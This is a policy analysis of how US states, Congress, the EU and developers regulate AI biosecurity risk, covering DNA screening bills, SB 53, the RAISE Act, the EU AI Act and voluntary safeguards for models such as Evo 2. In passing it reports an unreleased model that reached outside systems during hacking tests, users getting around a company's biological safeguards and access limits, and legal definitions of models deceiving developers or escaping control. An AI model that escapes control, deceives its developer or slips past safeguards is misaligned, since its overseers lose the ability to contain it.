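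The proposal goes well beyond the reporting duty in Biden's order. It is also stricter than the White House accord that Anthropic signed three months later, because developers would have to answer to the government. Anthropic would have to follow these rules itself, so the proposal is more persuasive than its chief executive's signature on the DNA letter. But "frontier developer" usually means a company with one of the strongest general-purpose models. Unless the law defined the term more broadly, it would not include a nonprofit with an excellent genome model.

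In their Harvard report, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cover biological AI tools in a separate chapter section, with its own findings and recommendations, rather than treating them as small chatbots. They think that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are spreading abilities that only state programs used to have. They worked with a team of law students on the legal options, and the report has appendices on legislative proposals, liability for biological risks from AI models, and the Defense Production Act.

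New legislation, liability and the Defense Production Act would put pressure on developers in different ways. New legislation could impose duties before a release. Liability would work mostly afterward, by making a developer pay for harm, and a small laboratory could not pay for the damage from a pandemic. The Defense Production Act is already law, so a president could use it without waiting for Congress, but only within its terms.

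### The objections

Cost is the objection to DNA screening that is easiest to answer. S. 3741 would let suppliers offer faster checks to universities and other institutions with good records, and would exempt plainly harmless sequences from customer checks. Suppliers could also ask the government for help with ambiguous orders. AEI supports universal screening, arguing that it protects the American biotechnology industry, so the bill has support among people who generally dislike regulation.

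The cost to developers is harder to dismiss. Commerce's 2024 estimate for its proposed reporting survey works out to about 330 hours a year for each company. At $50 an hour, that would be $16,500, more than it cost to train RoseTTAFold. A threshold based on training compute would exempt laboratories that train models that small, even if one of the models turned out to be dangerous.

Another worry is that a statute would lock in rules that AI soon makes obsolete. Hopkins lists adaptability among the main challenges for screening policy, along with gridlock in Congress and the risk that companies will capture their regulator. S. 3741 handles adaptability fairly well. Commerce would have to update the regulations at least every two years, and could provisionally add newly discovered threats to the list before a full review. But the bill also has Commerce consult industry experts on what to list,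 so the risk of capture remains.

*It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article in The Scientist, distinguishes the need to make screening mandatory from the need to improve the technology, which the debate tends to merge. A statute could make screening mandatory at once, but it could only fund improvements to the technology, not guarantee them.

The lack of agreed tests is a more serious objection to rules for models than to rules for DNA. NIST can check a screener by sending it sequences and counting what it misses, but no comparable test can establish that a genome model is safe to publish. Supporters of legislation can reply that Congress could have an agency develop the tests and revise them as models change. This is probably the only workable approach, but it requires Congress to give officials a lot of discretion over which models to delay. A Republican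 senator cited that discretion as one reason for stopping the bill that came closest to a vote.

### The attempt of September 29, 2026

By mid-September, public alarm about AI had brought some senators of both parties together. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that other senators were negotiating a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. But Trump still opposed regulation and Congress had no consensus, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the bipartisan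 talks had stalled by the morning of September 29.

While AI executives met Trump at the White House, Democratic Senator Mark Warner tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Frontier developers would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release and put a safety plan in place. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

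Warner asked for unanimous consent, which skips the normal debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, so the request failed without showing how many senators would have voted for the bill.

Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to address the growing number of differing state laws, warned against legislating hastily, and described AI as a race with China. Some of this is negotiable; for example, a court or panel could review the board's decisions. His warning about haste also has some merit, since Warner was asking the Senate to pass a bill that did not yet have a number.

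Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, responded to the preference for voluntary rules by asking whether companies heading for enormous stock market listings would put safety ahead of the share price. Even the White House accord, as quoted by Roll Call, includes the statement that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner promised to keep pushing the bill but expected Congress to be away until after the November 3 elections. Schatz wanted Congress to take up the issue in the weeks between the elections and the new year.

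Cruz also chairs the committee where both DNA bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 3029, are pending. He told the Senate that he was working on a bill about catastrophic AI risks with the majority leader, John Thune, and with Klobuchar, who co-sponsors S. 3741. If those three agree on a text, they could add DNA screening to it more easily than Warner could pass a bill on either subject alone.

### What lapses in January 2027

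The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not enacted by then expires. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text the next day, but it gets a new number and has to start the process over. H.R. 3029 would lose the most progress, because the House has already passed it and would have to do so again.

The annual defense bill is a possible way around this. Congress nearly always passes it, so sponsors of smaller measures often try to attach them. NSCEB (2026) reported in July that the House and Senate Armed Services Committees had both put several biotechnology provisions in their versions for 2027.

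NSCEB's legal authority will also expire soon, on December 31, 2026 (NSCEB, 2026), so the sponsors of S. 3741 will probably have to reintroduce their bill without the commission that helped inspire it. The White House policies have no expiry date, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that NIST's duties under NSTM-6 depend on available funding. The new Congress could therefore delay the screening system by withholding the money.

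## The case for state and European rules

Congress has not passed an AI safety law, and the companies that signed the White House accord can withdraw from it. But the largest AI developers already have legal duties concerning biological weapons under California and European Union law. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. These duties apply to private companies whether or not they take public money.

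Supporters of these laws argue that some government has to regulate first, and that rules in a few large jurisdictions are enough. Many of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California, and few could realistically stay out of New York or Europe. A company also tends to write one safety policy for a model and test it once, so a requirement in one place changes what it does everywhere. The Trump administration objects to this because legislators in Sacramento end up making rules for the whole country.

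Legislators wrote these laws with chatbots in mind, and the best-known biological design tools probably fall outside all of them.

### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

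The law addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. A model could do this in three ways: providing "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a biological weapon, autonomously committing crimes or hacking, or escaping human control.

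The legal definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that anyone could find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a chatbot that repeats a textbook does not meet it. The exclusion would not help the developer of a model that designs a new pathogen, because nobody has published the design.

A large frontier developer has to:

- publish a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it uses outside assessors, then review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days
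- publish a report no later than the release of each new frontier model, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

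Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish a more basic report. But the law's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them.

SB 53 sets no safety standard, so a company could comply by writing a weak framework and following it. But breaking a published framework is a violation, which makes SB 53 stronger than the White House accord. For a company with over $500 million in revenue, the fine is at most 0.2 percent of revenue per violation, so the publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry the company more.

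Incident reports under SB 53 would give little early warning of a biological danger. A critical safety incident generally means that somebody has already been hurt, or that the model has deceived its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, so a test showing that a model can help design a dangerous virus does not qualify. The public would learn of the test from the company's report, possibly on the day of release, and the company may black out details to protect public safety or national security.

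The whistleblower rules could lead to earlier warnings. A frontier developer may not punish employees who assess these risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. These rules cover dangers from any foundation model, including those trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as long as the employer is a frontier developer.

### New York's RAISE Act

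New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after the legislature agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

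The amendments brought the act close to California's, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The 2025 version covered "critical harm", which began at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the final version adopts California's catastrophic risk, with a threshold of 50. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. A Californian company therefore cannot avoid it by having no office there.

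Some differences remain. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They must also file disclosures with the state, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will enforce the act and can write regulations under it. The department could therefore add details without new legislation, but it could not change the thresholds in the statute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

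### Evo 2 under the state laws

The genome model Evo 2 is a good test of these laws because it is one of the largest biological models and its developers published the weights.

For SB 53 to cover Evo 2, the model would first have to be a foundation model. The law defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Evo 2 was trained on genomes from across the living world, which plausibly counts as broad data. Scientists use it to assess mutations and to generate DNA, which are arguably different tasks. But it produces only DNA sequences and scores for them, so its developers could reasonably deny that they designed it for general output.

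Evo 2's training used about one forty-fifth of the computing operations needed to reach the threshold. Even if the model had reached it, the Arc Institute, a nonprofit, would have needed $500 million in annual revenue to face the main duties. Nvidia, its research partner, earns far more than that, but research partners count as affiliates only if one controls the other or a third party controls both.

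Lowering the compute threshold alone would therefore not bring the next genome model under the rules. By contrast, the owner of Google DeepMind's protein models easily passes the revenue test, but AlphaFold's output is even narrower than Evo 2's.

SB 53 does cover specialized models that a developer fine-tunes from its own frontier model, because the developer has to add the compute for fine-tuning to the compute for the original training run. If a large AI company trains its flagship chatbot further on biological data, the result is still a frontier model. A start-up that did the same to somebody else's open-weight model would probably not be covered, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations.

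California's legislators acknowledged part of this gap in the act's findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need another law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027. But it must keep the law aimed at the frontier and at well-resourced developers, which would make it hard to recommend a separate threshold for biology like the one in President Biden's order.

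Compute may also be the wrong basis for a threshold, since design tools need much less computing power than chatbots. *Risky Business*, a web article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, recommends looking at the amount and kind of data used to train a tool. A model trained on the genomes of human viruses would then get more attention than a larger one trained on plant genomes. Nobody has yet turned this idea into a threshold that a state could enforce.

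### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the strictest of them cover models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue.

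The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer must also test the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The federal government has never imposed this kind of testing duty.

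| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Revenue needed for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Must the developer test the model? | Only as its own framework provides | Only as its own framework provides | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
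| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. No American law in force gives an official that power. A recall works best on models whose weights the developer has kept private.

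The act contains little about biology. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

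Under the safety chapter, every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. A model adds to this risk if it makes such weapons much easier for malicious people to design, acquire or use, or if it greatly increases the damage those people could do. The usual worry about biological design tools fits the second case.

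Signatories to the code must decide in advance how much of each risk they will accept, and they may not release a model that exceeds those limits. They must also give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. The company still chooses its own limits, as in California, but it has to defend them to a regulator that can open an investigation. If a serious incident involves a death, the company must file a first report within ten days.

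### Evo 2 under the EU AI Act

Evo 2 comes closer to the European threshold than to the American one. It used about 4.5 times too little compute, and a successor could make that up quickly. A genome model with 80 billion parameters, twice as many as Evo 2, and 21 trillion training tokens would need

6 × (80 × 10⁹) × (21 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations.

Crossing that line would matter only if the model were general-purpose, and the European texts point to different answers on whether it is. The act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the act, suggests that a model should qualify if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. Evo 2 easily meets both conditions, and its training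 task, predicting the next letter of DNA, is a form of self-supervision.

But in July 2025 the Commission published guidelines with a narrower test. As a rule of thumb, they treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Evo 2's training exceeded that threshold, but the model cannot generate any of these. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so a regulator could still try to cover a genome model, though the developer could cite the Commission's own guidance in its defense.

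Under the act, the Commission can designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk even if it falls below 10²⁵ operations. The criteria in the act's annex include the model's inputs and outputs, with "biological sequences" given as an example. This power would suit a small, dangerous design tool, but it applies only to general-purpose models, and the guidelines exclude nearly every model that handles only biological sequences from that category.

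A university or nonprofit might have another way to avoid the act's requirements, because the act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It is debatable whether this exemption covers a model whose weights any company can download.

Europe therefore has the strictest rules for chatbots that give advice about pathogens, but probably has no rules for models that design pathogens. The Commission could close much of this gap without new legislation by revising its guidelines, which is easier than amending SB 53.

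### DNA orders in Europe and Britain

European lawmakers, like American ones, have put their rules for synthetic DNA in a separate text. The Commission proposed a European Biotech Act on December 16, 2025, mostly to help biotechnology companies, especially in health. Its biosecurity provisions would require companies that sell synthetic DNA of concern or benchtop synthesizers to check that their customers have a legitimate need and to report suspicious orders.

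Those duties would apply to sales across the EU regardless of who funds the buyer, a feature critics find missing from the American screening policy of November 2026. The act is still a proposal and needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Its biosecurity part concerns physical products, so a developer that only publishes a model would have no screening duties under it.

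Britain acted earlier, publishing screening guidance in October 2024 for companies that supply synthetic DNA and for the people who buy it, but the guidance as published is voluntary. Hopkins lists Britain, the EU and New Zealand among the places pursuing screening in parallel with the United States.

### The federal case against state laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists three objections to these laws: fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, particularly for start-ups; some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models; and some regulate beyond their borders, which interferes with interstate commerce.

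The complaint about start-ups is the most persuasive in general, but it is weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A start-up that trains a model with less than 10²⁶ operations has no duties under either, and New York rewrote its act to match California's. The two states still differ on incident reports, so a large company needs to know both deadlines. This is a nuisance, but a company with half a billion dollars in revenue can manage it. The complaint would be stronger if many states passed their own rules for biological models, because small laboratories build many of them.

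The complaint about bias was aimed at a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, and has nothing to do with pathogens.

The complaint about borders raises a constitutional question. Courts have long read the Constitution's commerce clause to bar states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the affected farms were outside California. The Court held that changing how people did business in other states was not enough to make the law invalid. SB 53 treats Californian and outside developers alike, so it should survive a challenge on that ground.

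A better argument for federal rules, which is missing from the order, is that biological weapons are a national security matter and the most sensitive knowledge about them is classified. California's Office of Emergency Services cannot judge a company's pathogen tests as well as federal scientists could. This is a good reason to pass a federal law, but a weak reason to remove the state laws before one exists.

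### What became of the order's measures

The order gave several federal agencies something to do, and most of them were late.

| Measure | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | The department joined a suit against Colorado in April |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Missed, with no sign of publication since |
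| Notice barring listed states from some broadband money | March 11, 2026 | States were still waiting for guidance on that money in late September |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | The deadline depends on the missing list |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on overriding state laws | March 11, 2026 | Proposed in July |
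| Recommended bill to override state laws | None | The White House issued a legislative framework in March |

The Commerce Department's list matters most because other measures depend on it. *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026) reported in April that the department had neither completed nor announced it. The list would probably have included SB 53, because the order directs Commerce to look for laws that compel developers to disclose information in ways that may violate the First Amendment, and SB 53 mostly requires disclosure.

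A state on the list would lose access to "non-deployment" funds, the money left in a federal broadband program after networks are built. The order applies this penalty "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and the Institute for Law & AI describes it as something the Commerce Department "will attempt". The threat is hard to assess while nobody can spend the money. Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that senators of both parties were pressing the department to release guidance on how states could use it. Agencies also had to consider whether they could make other grants conditional on a state not enforcing its AI laws while it received the money.

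The FCC's disclosure standard is potentially the most direct threat to SB 53, since the order calls for it to override conflicting state rules. State attorneys general dispute that the FCC has this power. The FCC regulates communications, and the statute usually cited lets it remove state barriers to telecommunications services. In a letter quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*, the attorneys general wrote that the FCC could not extend this power to software "unless it was prepared to regulate the entire economy". California and 18 other states (2026), including Tennessee, which usually votes Republican, repeated the objection in a formal filing in January.

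The FTC's proposal is less of a threat to biosecurity rules. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the order asked the FTC to show how the federal ban on deceptive business practices could override state laws that make a model alter its truthful outputs. SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety methods and does not dictate what a model may answer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the commission cannot displace state AI laws when Congress has not done so (EFF, 2026).

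### Why an order cannot cancel a state law

The foundation's argument applies to the whole order. Under the Constitution's supremacy clause, a state law gives way to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, and an executive order is none of these. An order can override, or "preempt", a state law only if the president is using a power that the Constitution or a statute confers. An agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given it.

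No statute gives the president general power over state AI laws. The president effectively conceded this in the order, which directs White House officials to draft a preemption bill and describes the other measures as steps to take until a national standard exists. A developer that stopped publishing its safety framework in reliance on the order would have no defense if California's attorney general sued.

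Under one of its clauses, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The order does not trigger this clause, which adds little because a preempted law would be unenforceable anyway.

The administration can still ask a court to strike down a state law, but it must win on the Constitution or an existing statute. In Colorado, for example, xAI sued on April 9, 2026 to stop the state's algorithmic discrimination law before it took effect on June 30, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The Justice Department joined the case and alleged that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's announcement did not mention the new task force and that its complaint did not mention effects on other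 states.

*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that Colorado had repealed the law by July. The pressure may have helped the administration get what it wanted there. But a theory about racial and sexual discrimination would be useless against a law on catastrophic risk.

A case about a different California law is more relevant to SB 53. That law requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data, and xAI asked a federal court to block it. The court refused, and xAI appealed. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California has asked the appeals court to uphold the refusal because the law serves an important interest in informing the public. If xAI wins, other developers could use the ruling against SB 53's reports. If California wins, the state will be in a stronger position, but a refusal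 to block a law early in a case does not settle whether the law is valid.

### The states' reply

States have mostly ignored the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order appeared. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

Their political argument is that Congress has already considered and rejected preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. EDUCAUSE Review's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws* likewise says that both the states and Congress had rejected the administration's position before the order came out.

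California can also argue that it has made room for a national standard. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal rule, or even federal guidance, on incident reports in place of its own rule, provided the federal standard is at least roughly as strict and aims to reduce catastrophic risk. The act also blocks new local rules on the same subject, so California evidently shares the administration's dislike of a patchwork of rules, at least within the state.

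Only Congress can settle the dispute, and it has not passed a preemption statute. The order's recommendations for such a statute would exempt state laws on child safety, data centers and the state's own use of AI, but they do not mention biosecurity or catastrophic risk. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate draft that Stan described would preempt state laws but give the federal government power to block unsafe models.

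For biosecurity, the important part of any bill is what replaces the state laws it removes. If a statute removed SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing them, no American law would require developers of the strongest chatbots to assess or disclose biological risks. Almost nothing would change for the developers of Evo 2, who have no such duty under either state law.

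## The case for voluntary safeguards

The developers of Evo 2 kept viruses that infect people out of the training data and tested the model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights, though no law required them to do either. Many scientists who build biological design tools think governments should leave such decisions to developers, at least for now, and put compulsory rules on DNA orders instead.

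Protein designers set out their own promises in *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024). In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a report for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Rivera (2025) reviews the main proposals for controlling these tools and finds several premature or poorly targeted. Rivera is not permanently opposed to rules, however, and the report also contains some of the best arguments against relying on goodwill.

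### The argument for open models

Nearly everyone who uses a design tool wants to make something useful. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* cites the world's first computationally designed protein medicine, SKYCovione. The institute helped develop this COVID-19 vaccine, which is made in South Korea. Rivera gives new antibodies and antivenoms as further examples.

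The harm from biological design tools is still hypothetical. In 2023, Moulange and colleagues knew of no public record of anyone trying to make a weapon with one. This is weak evidence that the tools are safe, because a secret state program would leave no such record, but it means regulators have no past cases to learn from. Members of Rosetta Commons (2025), a network of laboratories that develops protein design software, told the government that there was too little evidence about the real risks of purely computational research. They also warned that even non-binding guidance can affect research through the incentives and precedents it creates.

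Supporters of openness often point to AlphaFold 3. Google DeepMind described the model in Nature in 2024 without releasing its code, and a group of scientists protested in an open letter. Even the paper's peer reviewers had not seen the code, according to Rivera. Outsiders could submit only ten jobs a day, with a fixed list of small molecules, so they could not properly test the developers' claims. The signatories also expected other laboratories to waste time rebuilding the model, as researchers had already done with AlphaFold 2.

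Open weights also let scientists adapt a model to their own problem. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, Epoch AI's survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, found that about one in five started from an existing model. Developers built 58 of them on ESM-2, a family of open protein models. If ESM-2 had been available only through a website, those developers could have sent it queries but not retrained it.

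Designs also often fail in the laboratory. When researchers tested AI-designed genomes for a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, 16 of them, or about 5.6 percent, worked, ScienceBlog reported. Making large DNA molecules and getting them into living cells is still slow and expensive, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. This is a serious obstacle for an amateur, but much less so for a well-equipped laboratory that can test about 18 designs to get one that works. Rivera expects better tools to reduce failures before long.

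The last argument is that fixed rules become outdated quickly. For example, President Biden's executive order set the reporting threshold for biological models at 10²³ training operations. By Rivera's figures, training took 1.38 × 10²³ operations for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of existing proteins, and 2.14 × 10²⁰ for RFdiffusion, which designs new ones. The order would have covered AlphaFold 3 but not RFdiffusion, although Rivera thinks the ability to design proteins could create more hazards.

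That is a good argument against compute thresholds but a weaker one against rules in general, because an agency could keep updating the tests it requires. Rivera would prefer thresholds based on what a model can do, but points out that few suitable tests exist for design tools.

### What the protein designers promised

The community commitments grew out of an AI safety meeting that the Institute for Protein Design held in October 2023. When UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* announced them, more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries had signed. By April 2025, 186 had signed. The signatories include David Baker, the Harvard geneticist George Church, and Patrick Hsu and Brian Hie, who led the work on Evo 2.

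There are ten commitments. The signatories promise, among other things, to:

- buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and help improve the screening
- keep evaluating their software, and look for and reduce any meaningful risks
- report concerning research practices
- meet regularly, in secure settings, to review what the tools can do.

Openness is the default, and signatories should restrict access to a system only if it has "identified meaningful and unresolved risks". A developer may publish a model unless somebody finds a serious problem with it, whereas a licensing law would require the developer to show that the model was safe enough. When nobody knows how to measure the danger, this difference determines whether most models can be published.

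Some signatories have done what they promised. Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft worked on the 2025 study that found and helped fix the weakness in DNA screening software. Signatories also made the promise about buying DNA several weeks before the White House made it a condition of federal funding. But they face no penalties for breaking the commitments, and each decides how to carry them out.

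Protein designers are much more willing to accept compulsory rules for DNA. Baker and Church (2024), in *Protein design meets biosecurity*, proposed storing the sequence of every synthetic gene in repositories that investigators would open only in emergencies. DNA suppliers would bear most of the burden, but protein designers would bear some too, since they order a lot of DNA and would have to let someone keep a record of their unpublished designs.

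### Leaving pathogen data out

A developer can remove dangerous sequences from a model's training data. The Evo 2 team excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants. ScienceBlog reported that the finished model did poorly on those viruses, and no better than chance on some tasks. The team then published the weights, the code and the remaining training data, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025).

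Most users lose nothing when some viruses are filtered out of Evo 2's training data, because the model still works well on human genes and bacteria. It is less useful to scientists who want to design vaccines against the missing viruses. The protection is also weak once the weights are public. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found that retraining protein models on the missing data can cheaply restore what they lost. Rivera therefore does not want governments to rely mainly on filtering.

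Some researchers would restrict the data itself. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into risk tiers and controlling access to the riskiest. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Rivera accepts tiers for a small amount of high-risk data, and suggests copying an NIH program in which researchers are screened and trained once instead of for every project. But vaccine developers need much of the same data, and rich laboratories could get around the limits by generating their own.

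### Restricting access to vetted users

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is a good example of managed access, though it is a reasoning model specialized for biology and so closer to a chatbot than to Evo 2. OpenAI launched it in April 2026 for selected American organizations and opened it to eligible ones worldwide in September. An organization cannot get access just by buying a subscription. It must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have its own controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure environment, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Laboratories at American universities can apply through a separate plan, described in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

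Because OpenAI keeps the weights, it can cut off a user who breaks the terms. But few academic developers could manage access this way. Rivera notes that they would have to pay for servers, maintain the service without extra staff and decide which strangers to trust, which they aren't trained to do. For these reasons, and because nobody has defined which abilities would justify managed access, Rivera concludes that it is "not the most appropriate control" for today's design tools. If a future tool does need it, Rivera would have the Energy Department's national laboratories host the model.

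Access controls also block some legitimate users and admit some unauthorized ones. Experts interviewed for Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) suggested that the safeguards on general-purpose models often block harmless research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that some users had got around its biological safeguards, including its regional access limits. The Congressional Research Service notes that these users were working scientists and that the company did not assert that they meant harm. Anthropic had also restricted its Mythos Preview model to vetted cybersecurity partners in April, and reports of unauthorized access followed within days, according to Teran.

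### Review before release

A developer can also ask outsiders to look for dangers before it publishes. Google DeepMind told GeekWire that it had consulted comprehensively, including with outside experts, before releasing AlphaFold. Such a review can lead to a partial release. EvolutionaryScale, for example, trained the open version of its protein model ESM3 without proteins unique to viruses and removed its ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins.

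Review is the voluntary measure best suited to open models, because it takes place while the developer can still change its mind about release. But the developer chooses the reviewers, need not publish their findings and can ignore their advice.

### Company risk frameworks

The largest AI companies have turned such reviews into written procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sorts models into three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Models in the lowest tier offer little more than public sources do. Models in the second give novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Models in the highest tier can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process using laboratory equipment without human help.

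OpenAI tests each covered model before deployment for signs that it has reached a new tier. Passing these tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a worrying result does not prove that the model has one, so the company also uses expert testers and outside evaluations. It has treated some models as having reached a new tier because it could not rule this out. If the risk remaining after safeguards is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has reduced the risk.

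This framework is only partly voluntary, because OpenAI wrote it to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework is the company's own and can go beyond the law. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal tests of its hacking ability, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning and began preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework. A government agency could hardly have rewritten a regulation so quickly, but the same flexibility lets a company loosen its own rules within a few weeks.

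### How common the safeguards are

Epoch AI found documented safeguards in only 3.2 percent of the biological models it surveyed, and more than half of those with safeguards were general-purpose models. Of the most advanced general-purpose models, 95 percent had safeguards, compared with 1.4 percent of the other biological models, or about 17 of nearly 1,200. Roughly six of those 17 were trained on filtered data.

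The low figure does not by itself show that developers are careless. Nearly half of the models design proteins or small drug molecules, and many probably need no safeguard. Epoch AI did not try to determine which models need safeguards or whether the existing ones work. It also counted only safeguards that developers had documented, and used AI to extract most of the information, though staff checked every reported safeguard by hand.

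More worryingly, only 3 percent of the models had a documented risk assessment or a test for dangerous abilities. The case for voluntary safeguards depends on developers looking for risks and then deciding what to do about them, but for most of the models there is no public evidence that anyone looked.

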